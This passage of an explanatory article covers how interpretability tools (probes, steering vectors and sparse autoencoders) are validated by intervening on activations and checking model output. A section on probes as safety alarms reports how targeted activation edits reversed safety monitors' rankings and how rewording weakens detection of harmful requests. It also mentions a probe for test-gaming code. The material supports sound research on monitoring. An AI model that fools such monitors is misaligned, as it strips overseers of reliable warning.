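# Validating interpretability methods by their effects on model behaviour

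## Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, and how output can test them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Engineers design the process that trains a large language model, but they don't choose the method the trained model uses to answer a question. That method results from training, which adjusts billions of numbers in the model. Interpretability researchers try to describe the method. For instance, they ask whether a model internally records that a text is in French or that a request is harmful, and whether and how that record affects the reply.

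Descriptions of this kind are easy to produce but hard to check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review, collects cases in which a convincing description later turned out to be false. In one case, researchers interpreted a direction inside BERT, an early language model, by reading the texts that activated it most strongly, and they gave it quite different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. People can find plausible meanings even for arbitrarily chosen directions. The review therefore treats every description as a hypothesis, to be judged by whether it predicts what the network does. One way to test a description is to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the description implies.

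### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer combines information from that token and the earlier ones and adds the result to the token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of four models used in the experiments in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers.

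We can picture an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and the more strongly a concept is present, the further the point lies along that direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and the three tools below all rely on it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that some concepts work this way, from a strong version, that all do. The weak version has a good deal of support, but some models are counterexamples to the strong one.

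### Probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads activations. It consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in the activation h, and a constant b:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so p serves as a probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe predicts "French" whenever w·h + b is above zero. To train it, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts w and b, but not the model, until the predictions match the labels.

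High accuracy on new texts shows only that the label can be read from the activation. People who train probes usually also hope that the model uses this information. If it does, pushing activations along w should make the model write more French, and removing each activation's component along w should make it write less.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector starts from the handle. The researcher collects N pairs of texts, one member of each pair showing some trait and the other showing its opposite, and averages the differences between their activations:

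d = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

While the model runs, a multiple of this vector goes into the activation at the chosen layer:

h ← h + αd

A negative strength α should reduce the trait. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair have in common and leaves any consistent differences, including ones the researcher didn't intend, such as one set being longer or more formal.

Raj used Contrastive Activation Addition, in which each pair is one prompt with two opposed answers, and the activation is taken at the answer's position. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, wanted vectors for topics such as coffee, which can appear anywhere in a sentence. They averaged activations over all tokens instead and got much better results.

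A researcher who calls d "the politeness direction" predicts that adding it at positive strengths makes replies politer and at negative strengths makes them ruder, without changing other things. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested whether the size of the gap between activations on positive and negative examples is related to how strongly a trait appears in steered text. It found no meaningful relation across 50 behaviours, so researchers have to run the steered model and read its output to see whether a vector works.

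### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to name a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without being told what to find. It is a separate two-layer network trained on a large stock of activations. The encoder computes a strength for each of a great many features:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions dᵢ, plus a constant c:

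ĥ = c + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first part penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions, without making the code any sparser.

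In the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

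Features in an SAE are initially identified only by number. A person or a language model then labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues divide the claim that a label fits its feature into two parts. The feature is specific if the labelled concept is reliably present in the text whenever the feature is active. It influences behaviour if changing its strength changes the output in the expected way. Only the second part depends on how the model uses the feature, and testing it requires an intervention.

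Their procedure begins by writing the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever the SAE missed, h = ĥ + error. They then fix one feature's strength at a chosen value v, leave the error exactly as it was, and let the remaining layers run. Because everything else cancels, the edit comes down to

h′ = h + (v − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

Setting v to zero removes, or ablates, the feature. If the feature was inactive on a token, ablating it changes nothing, and clamping the feature to v is the same as adding the steering vector v times dᵢ.

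Keeping the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reproduce, is important because dropping it can change the model's output. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An experimenter who swapped in the reconstruction and changed a feature at the same time could not tell which change had altered the output.

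When Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A feature that fires on bugs in computer code was more informative because it worked in both directions. Clamping it high on correct code made the model invent an error message, and clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the result the code would have given without the bug. They had based the label only on texts where the feature fires, so activating it in texts where it was silent tested whether the label could be used to predict its effect. However, the evidence consists of chosen examples, and they did not rigorously compare their features with other ways of steering.

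### Three levels of causal claim

Saying that a label is readable, that a push changes the output, and that a feature caused a particular reply are three different claims, and papers often slide between them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort them with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence for one level does not license a claim at the next. Their running example is refusal, the behaviour of a model that declines a harmful request:

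| Level | Question | Evidence it needs | What still does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusing? | Activations recorded on prompts where the model refused and where it complied | That this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Runs with the activations altered, compared with ordinary runs | That this is the only mechanism, or that it will hold against new tricks |
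| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model gave in, would a different activation have made it refuse? | The observed run, plus a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes | That the same change works on other prompts |

In Pearl's notation, the first level concerns p(y | h), the probability of an output given that one observes the activation h. The second concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of the output when the experimenter sets the activation to h̃. These probabilities can differ. For example, if something in an earlier layer affects both the activation and whether the model refuses, a probe on the activation could predict refusals perfectly even though changing the activation has no effect on them.

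Probes are on the first level, and SAE labels are too when the only evidence for them is the text on which a feature fires. Joshi and colleagues cite a result by Heap and colleagues that such labels can score well even on random structure. Steering, clamping and ablation reach the second level.

Joshi and colleagues think that rerunning a neural network with one activation changed is not enough to establish a counterfactual claim, the third level, even though the prompt and random seed can be kept the same. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but answers "Rome" when the experimenter pastes in the layer-5 activation from "The Colosseum is in". This shows the effect of the paste. Pasting also changes how the rest of the network processes everything else, so concluding that layer 5 holds the location requires a detailed account of which internal variables exist and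 which of them stayed fixed. Few studies have one, and most claims that sound counterfactual are based on interventions.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method justified, typically because they used a verb such as "encodes" to describe a result from a probe or an ablation. This figure is uncertain because language models did the rating, and their agreement on how strong each claim was reached only 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Discounting mere habits of phrasing also lowers the share to 47%. Many authors who write "encodes" probably mean only that the information can be read off, but a reader who takes the word literally will expect the finding to hold in situations nobody tested.

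Some researchers doubt that the upper level is worth the effort. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical tasks carefully and judge methods by their success on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is weak evidence about other tasks unless it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the first and fail on the rest. In practice, both positions call for much the same experiment, an intervention with enough controls that few rival explanations survive.

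### What a behavioural test needs

Raj's study of steering vectors is a useful example because it has nearly all the parts of a test based on model output and keeps them separate. It covers four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal.

The first part is a baseline from the unmodified model. Each test question offers two answers, one that matches the behaviour and one that opposes it, and the score is the average share of probability the model gives to the matching answer. The gain is the score at strength α minus the score at strength zero, on the same questions. Without the subtraction, even a vector with no effect would score well on a model that was already sycophantic.

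The next step is to add the vector at a range of strengths, α. Raj tried nine, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A direction that carries a trait should raise it on one side of zero and lower it on the other, and testing this requires more than one strength. Because activations are larger in some layers and models than in others, an α of 1 may be a small change in one layer and a large change in another. The study therefore also reports the length of the added vector relative to that of a typical activation.

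Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change what it writes, so a test needs a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal length. In Raj's experiments, the learned directions did substantially better than these random ones. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories from an OLMo model along a probe's direction and measured a category labelled "social", but at two high strengths the random vector alone lowered the measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Steering downwards with the probe's direction at the lower of these strengths reduced it by about 24 points, so the random vector caused a drop more than a quarter as large. The probe's direction still clearly beat the control, by 24 points when steering upwards and 18 when steering downwards.

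That experiment used a single random vector, which may have been unrepresentative. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, scaled each to the length of the steering vector, and subtracted their effect from the results it reported. The adjusted results varied little from one random vector to the next. Matching only the length may also be too weak a control, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions can miss most of what the network responds to. Raj therefore added two stricter controls. One is a vector built from the same texts with shuffled labels, and the other is matched for how much it disturbs the model's output on unrelated text.

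Another check is whether the model still works. Raj allowed a steering strength only if accuracy on three standard question sets fell by no more than a fixed limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of the error margin. For free text, the equivalent check is coherence, meaning grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Templeton and colleagues mostly clamped features to between −10 and 10 times their natural maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

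Last, the test needs held-out prompts. Raj's study searched nine layers and eight non-zero strengths for each behaviour, 72 settings in all, and the best of 72 noisy scores will overstate how well that setting works (selection noise). For sycophancy, the study used 900 examples to build the vector, 300 to choose the setting and another 300 to test it. It froze the setting before the test, so nobody could pick another after a bad result.

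The gains in behaviour held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the selection data and the fresh data, but accuracy was preserved less reliably. Under the 1-point budget, only 37.5% of the chosen settings kept both their gain and their accuracy on new questions, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point budget. Part of the shortfall may be sampling noise, since sets of 1,200 to 1,500 questions can hardly detect a one-point change. But the held-out test also covered only some kinds of prompt. Some settings that passed it damaged abilities outside the three question sets, and effects measured on two-way choices carried over unevenly to free writing.

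### Success rate and coherence

Bhalla and colleagues made an early case for judging interpretability tools by their effects on model output, and proposed two measures. Intervention success rate is the share of outputs in which a concept appears after the researcher turns up the matching feature. The coherence–intervention trade-off plots the quality of the text against that success rate. The second measure is needed because incoherent text can score well on the first. When asked for its favourite song of the century, one of their steered models gave a title and artist that were just the word "yoga" repeated, which counts as a success under the first measure.

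They amplified ten simple topics, including chess, snow and San Francisco, in four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. They tested each model on 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" To compare tools with different scales, they measured how far each edit moved the activation as a fraction of the activation's length. A judge model scored coherence. Human raters scored 100 outputs per model without knowing where the outputs came from, and the correlation between their scores and the judge's ranged from 0.71 to 0.94.

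Two tools simpler than an SAE, the logit lens and the tuned lens, performed best on these topics. The logit lens applies the matrix the model uses to score next tokens to an activation, and the tuned lens adds a learned adjustment. Both can be run in reverse to convert a higher score for "yoga" into an edit of the activation. They reached success rates of roughly 0.5 and 0.6 while the text stayed about as coherent as normal. SAEs needed much larger edits, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute mainly to wrong labels. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee was sometimes about beans. Their SAE edits also left out the error term, so even the smallest edit introduced the full reconstruction error. The test also favours the lenses because it counts the words whose scores they raise. Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens for concepts with no obvious word, such as writing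 in French.

All the tools did worse than asking the model to talk about the topic. AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, found something similar. The SAE edits and the lens edits for the same topic were at right angles or close to it, even where both worked. If two such different edits can both make the model talk about yoga, the success of either one is not good evidence that it has found where the model stores the idea.

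The probes in the same study classified their training and test sentences with 100% accuracy for every topic and model, but they were among the weaker tools for steering. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had often learned accidental patterns in the sentences rather than the topic.

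## Probes that detect a trait without controlling it

The probes of Bhalla and colleagues classified perfectly and steered badly, and a model with only two numbers per activation is enough to show how that can happen. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are equal on every text anyone has recorded. The model answers "yes" when its logit, the raw score that it converts into a probability, is above zero:

logit = 2h₂

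A probe that reads only h₁ predicts every answer correctly. At an activation of (1, 1), the logit is 2. Adding 3 to h₁ gives (4, 1) and leaves the logit at 2, while adding 3 to h₂ gives (1, 4) and raises the logit to 8. The intervention shows that the probe reads a value that doesn't affect the logit, because it creates a combination of h₁ and h₂ that never occurs in the data. Testing the probe on more texts of the same kind wouldn't show this, since h₁ and h₂ match in those texts too.

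Training would rarely produce a probe that reads only h₁. Most procedures penalise large weights, and with two identical inputs the penalty is lowest when both get the same weight. The probe's direction is then (1, 1), and a push of length 3 along it adds about 2.1 to each number and moves the logit by 4.2. This push has some effect on the answer, though less than a push of the same length along h₂.

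### Two equally accurate probes

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, describes what looks like a real case of a probe detecting a trait without controlling it, in the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Yap wanted to steer five traits that matter when a model works as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and risk calibration, which here means a willingness to try new or uncertain approaches. The training data were 1,520 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it.

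Yap trained nine SAEs at different depths of the model and, for each trait, used the one whose features best separated the two kinds of prompt. A linear probe then learned to tell the prompts apart from the feature strengths at the last token. Since every feature has a direction dᵢ, the probe's weights wᵢ convert directly into a steering vector:

v = Σ wᵢdᵢ

To test the vectors, Yap gave the model 50 tasks and tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user questions. Yap ran each task once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. The unmodified model mostly asked for help. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10, a difference of 1.01 standard deviations.

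The probes for risk calibration and tool use had almost the same R² (the share of variation in the labels that a probe accounts for), at 0.795 and 0.792. At strength 3, the tool-use vector raised tool calls other than questions by 0.39 standard deviations. In Yap's main comparison, the risk vector didn't raise them at any strength. It mostly made the model do less, and the model called no tool in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering.

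Both vectors came from the same SAE at the same layer and had similar lengths, so the SAE, layer and length can't explain the difference. The two probes were also nearly at right angles (cosine similarity −0.017), so the risk probe wasn't just a poor copy of the tool-use probe. Yap concludes that the risk direction correlates with cautious or bold behaviour but doesn't help produce it.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Yap reports no random-direction control, and the pushes were very large (by Yap's measure, 12.8 times the typical size of an activation for the tool-use vector at strength 3). Any push that large might reduce activity as the risk vector did. Yap's comparison across traits also reports that the risk vector at strength 2 had an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on risk-taking, measured as the share of tool calls that run code or handle files in ways that could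 change something. The same comparison shows a rise of 0.26 in tool use, which is hard to reconcile with the main result of zero.

Another problem is that the labels described which prompt the model was reading, not what it went on to do, so an R² of 0.795 doesn't show that the probe could predict risk-taking in the 50 tasks. The results still support a narrower finding, that two probes with the same R² can produce very different steering vectors.

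### Why the best detector may steer poorly

One reason a probe can detect a trait without controlling it is that its direction is chosen partly to cancel noise. Suppose a trait adds 1 to one activation, h₁, while something irrelevant, such as the length of the text, adds the same random amount to both h₁ and a second activation, h₂. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, because the subtraction cancels the noise and leaves the trait. The average difference between texts with and without the trait is (1, 0), since the trait doesn't affect h₂. If later layers read h₁, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction, (1, −1), moves h₁ by only 0.71. If later layers compute h₁ − h₂, the probe's direction is the better one to push. We can't tell from the geometry of the data which of these the model does.

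Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class averages, as in an ordinary steering vector, Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes w a probe that corrects for noise, and a very large λ turns w into Δμ. The experiments tested 13 values of λ, plus Δμ itself, on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction would do better just by disturbing the model more.

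In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ used as a probe. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But for truthfulness, the strong probes shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, they steered about as well as Δμ.

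Steering can also fail because it is applied at the wrong time or in the wrong layers. Yap's autonomy vector had almost no effect when it was added only while the model was writing its reply and not while it was reading the prompt. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering along a probe's direction at one layer disappeared a few layers later, but the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted through to the output. Some concepts may be present in a form that the output step can't use directly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 families of concepts on how accessible they were to that step, and the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models.

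Sometimes a probe fails to control a trait because it is a weak detector. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares three directions meant to capture a model's tendency to give up its answer. Removing the directions with validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although even the lower score was statistically significant. Removing the one that scored 0.778 cut the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to set a threshold, and weak detection can't explain the result for Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes, which were nearly perfect detectors.

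### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction may also combine parts that affect the output with parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed one such direction. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements with an instruction to deceive, and it answered True or False. The probe was a published "truth direction" that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

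An SAE splits the probe's reading into one term per feature, apart from a constant and the reconstruction error:

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Each feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score, where fᵢ is the feature's strength on the current text and w·dᵢ is its alignment with the probe, which is the same for every text. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by alignment. They made a second ranking from gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a feature's strength would shift the model's preference between True and False. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small part of either list.

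They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Every answer remained a valid True or False. The size of the edit doesn't explain the results either. Ablating the best-aligned features removed more than twice as much of the activation as ablating the features high in both rankings, but it flipped half as many answers.

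Choosing features by alignment alone works badly because it leaves out strength. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 that never fires on these statements contributes nothing to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 10 contributes 3. Tiwari and colleagues chose the set in the top row by both alignment and strength. They used the probe and the activations, without looking at the model's answers, and this set flipped more answers than any other.

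Despite the paper's title, the probe's direction as a whole was also causal. Removing it flipped 18.1% of answers, barely more than the best 16 features did. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against inferring a probe's meaning from the features closest to it. That contrast also narrowed when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Features that ranked high in both rankings then flipped 12.2% of answers, while the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

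Calling any of these features "truth features" would also be an overstatement, because they push the model towards answering True whether or not the statement is true. In a run on 800 statements, ablating the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

The method failed on another probe, trained to recognise code that passes visible tests by hardcoding the answers. Only 26% of that probe's signal survived the SAE's reconstruction, and the rest was in the error term. Ablating SAE features therefore barely changed what the probe read from the original activations, so the experiment couldn't show which features mattered.

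### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers already worried that a probe might learn to do the task on its own instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

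Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. This higher selectivity makes the linear probe's success better evidence about ELMo.

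*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is rather trivial and unlike real language, because it always gives a word like "love" the same tag, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. Researchers still use adapted forms of the control. For probes on a model's written reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions in the reasoning instead of to words, because those probes could use position as a shortcut.

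A selective probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed the information and looked at how BERT's word predictions changed. They trained a linear classifier for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

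Removing information about broad parts of speech from BERT's representations cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletion cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't make BERT's predictions worse. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate with the damage from removal, although with so few properties only a very strong correlation would have been detectable.

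The weak spot in this test is the removal step, which can damage more than the targeted property. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the test for detailed parts of speech, and the procedure removed 765 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy dropped to 14.6%, but removing 765 random directions lowered it to 4.9%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT used parts of speech. Random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties tested. With a gentler method that removes one direction per tag, accuracy was 65.4% after targeted removal and 93.9% after random removal, which supports the original claim that BERT uses parts of speech.

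Removal can also be incomplete. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes to check whether an edit had changed the intended property and whether it had left another one alone. They studied whether BERT matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. Elazar's removal method scored 0.33 out of 1 for completeness and 0.78 for leaving the other property intact. A method that used the same kind of classifier to switch singular to plural scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because every singular subject has a plural counterpart, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so an erased activation may be unlike any the checking probes were given.

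In the two-number model, deleting h₁ leaves the same information in h₂. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues on similar grounds that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether a model depends on the information. Training a new probe after the ablation shows whether the label is still readable.

### Probes as alarms

A probe used only to raise a warning doesn't need to be causal. In the two-number model, a probe on h₁ predicts every answer and works as an alarm as long as h₁ and h₂ agree. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's probes for detecting misuse of Gemini, which serve this purpose. An alarm still has to predict the right thing. Researchers usually train probes on labels of the model's input, but Atticus Geiger suggested in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* that probes trained to predict what the model will do might be more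 relevant to safety.

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built separate probes for harmful requests and unsafe replies. In one example, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refuses. The request probe gives a score of 0.998, and the reply probe gives 0.069. Both scores are right, but an alarm based on the request probe would have gone off over a harmless reply.

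The reply probe is a linear classifier that reads the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. Its labels came from judge models, which rated the replies as safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues kept all copies of a request together in either the training or the test data, so the probe couldn't score well by memorising requests. It reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama, and between 0.889 and 0.938 on three other models. On harmful requests alone, it reached 0.973 on Llama, so it was doing more than recognising dangerous topics. However, if the judges shared a mistake, a prediction that matched it would count as correct, and Li and colleagues didn't test the reply probe on requests from an outside source.

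Their causal evidence is much less clear. With an earlier set of probes, they used three methods to estimate how strongly an intervention affected each prompt, and required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair. Two of the three pairs had correlations between −0.20 and 0.05, and all four models failed the test. An operator can still use a probe that predicts well without resolving the disagreement between these methods.

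But the lack of a causal link matters once someone or something can separate the signal from the behaviour. Li and colleagues made small targeted changes to the activations that their earlier probes read, while keeping the replies fixed by design. In all ten tests, this nearly or completely reversed the probes' rankings of safe and unsafe cases. The changes are equivalent to adding 3 to h₁. An attacker using this method would need direct access to the activations.

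An AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, so it doesn't give the detection rate at the single threshold a working alarm has to use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes setting thresholds on whole sessions, because a single false flag can interrupt harmless work. The thresholds stay fixed on new datasets, where the rate of false alarms may differ.

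Ordinary rewording can make monitors worse at detecting harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests scored at least 0.998 AUROC on prompts like those in their training data. On reworded prompts, the models themselves refused 32% of the harmful requests and about 5% of the benign ones. Latent Guard, a published monitor that reads activations, caught 23% of the harmful requests when set to flag the same share of benign ones.

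## AxBench and the dispute over steering with sparse autoencoders

Researchers hoped that SAE features, unlike probes used only for detection, could also control what a model writes, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler tools on hundreds of concepts, and the SAEs did badly. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the problem is the SAEs themselves, the labels on their features or the way people choose features.

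### Concepts, tests and ratings

The concepts in AxBench come from labels for SAE features. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia hosts labels that a language model wrote for many of these SAEs' features. Wu, Arora and colleagues took 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Every concept therefore comes with an SAE feature that should match it. Most of the other methods have to learn the concept from example texts that a language model wrote.

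AxBench tests detection and steering separately. In the detection test, each method uses the activations for new texts to score how strongly a concept is present. The difference in means used for ordinary steering vectors had the highest AUROC. Linear probes scored almost as high, and SAEs weren't competitive.

In the steering test, the model gets an ordinary instruction and the method has to make the reply include the concept. Each concept has ten instructions. The researcher tries a range of strengths on five of them, then scores the best strength on the other five. For prompting, which has no strength to tune, a language model writes a passage telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers, and the researcher puts this passage before the instruction.

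A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then gives each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. C is for how well the reply includes the concept, I for whether it responds to the instruction, and F for fluency. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is zero, the score is zero.

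Two replies in a later study, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), show the effect of this rule. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave the reply 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

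Since the ratings are whole numbers, a single reply can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The SAE's average for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.191, so at least 81% of its replies got a zero on one of the three scales. Prompting averaged 1.075 on the same concepts, so more than half of its replies got no zeros.

The rule also makes the score sensitive to small mistakes by the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a "cavalry" feature, and Gemma changed a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. The judge gave 1 for fluency, 1 for the instruction and 0 for the concept. If it had given 1 for the concept, the reply would have scored 1 instead of 0. Such errors may matter less in comparisons between methods. In a human study reported in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), people ranked five steering methods in the same order as the judge, although the judge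 was stricter about fluency.

### Prompting first, SAEs near the bottom

These are the steering scores for three of the four combinations:

| Method | What it changes | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | Activations, through a small trained edit | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | Weights, through small trained additions | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
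| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along an ordinary steering vector | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Activations, along the labelled feature's direction | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | The same, for the feature that best detects the concept | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | Activations, along the probe's direction | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

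The best fine-tuning method almost matched prompting on the smaller model but scored about 0.3 below prompting on the larger one. SAEs scored below the ordinary steering vector in all three columns, though only slightly at layer 31.

For SAE-A, Wu, Arora and colleagues ignored the existing label and used labelled examples to find the feature that best detected the concept, but this didn't improve steering. The probes had the lowest steering scores in the table, although they were among the best detectors. Bhalla and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern with ten topics.

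### Features that respond and features that produce

The first reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), argued that the fault was in the choice of features. It distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly push the model towards certain words. People usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which is a poor way to find output features.

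Arad and colleagues give each feature a separate score for each role. They first apply the logit lens to the feature's direction to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list.

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while the researcher amplifies the feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature on that text. Among the 20 tokens, the researcher finds the one that now ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the model's vocabulary has V tokens, then

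P = (1 − r/V) p

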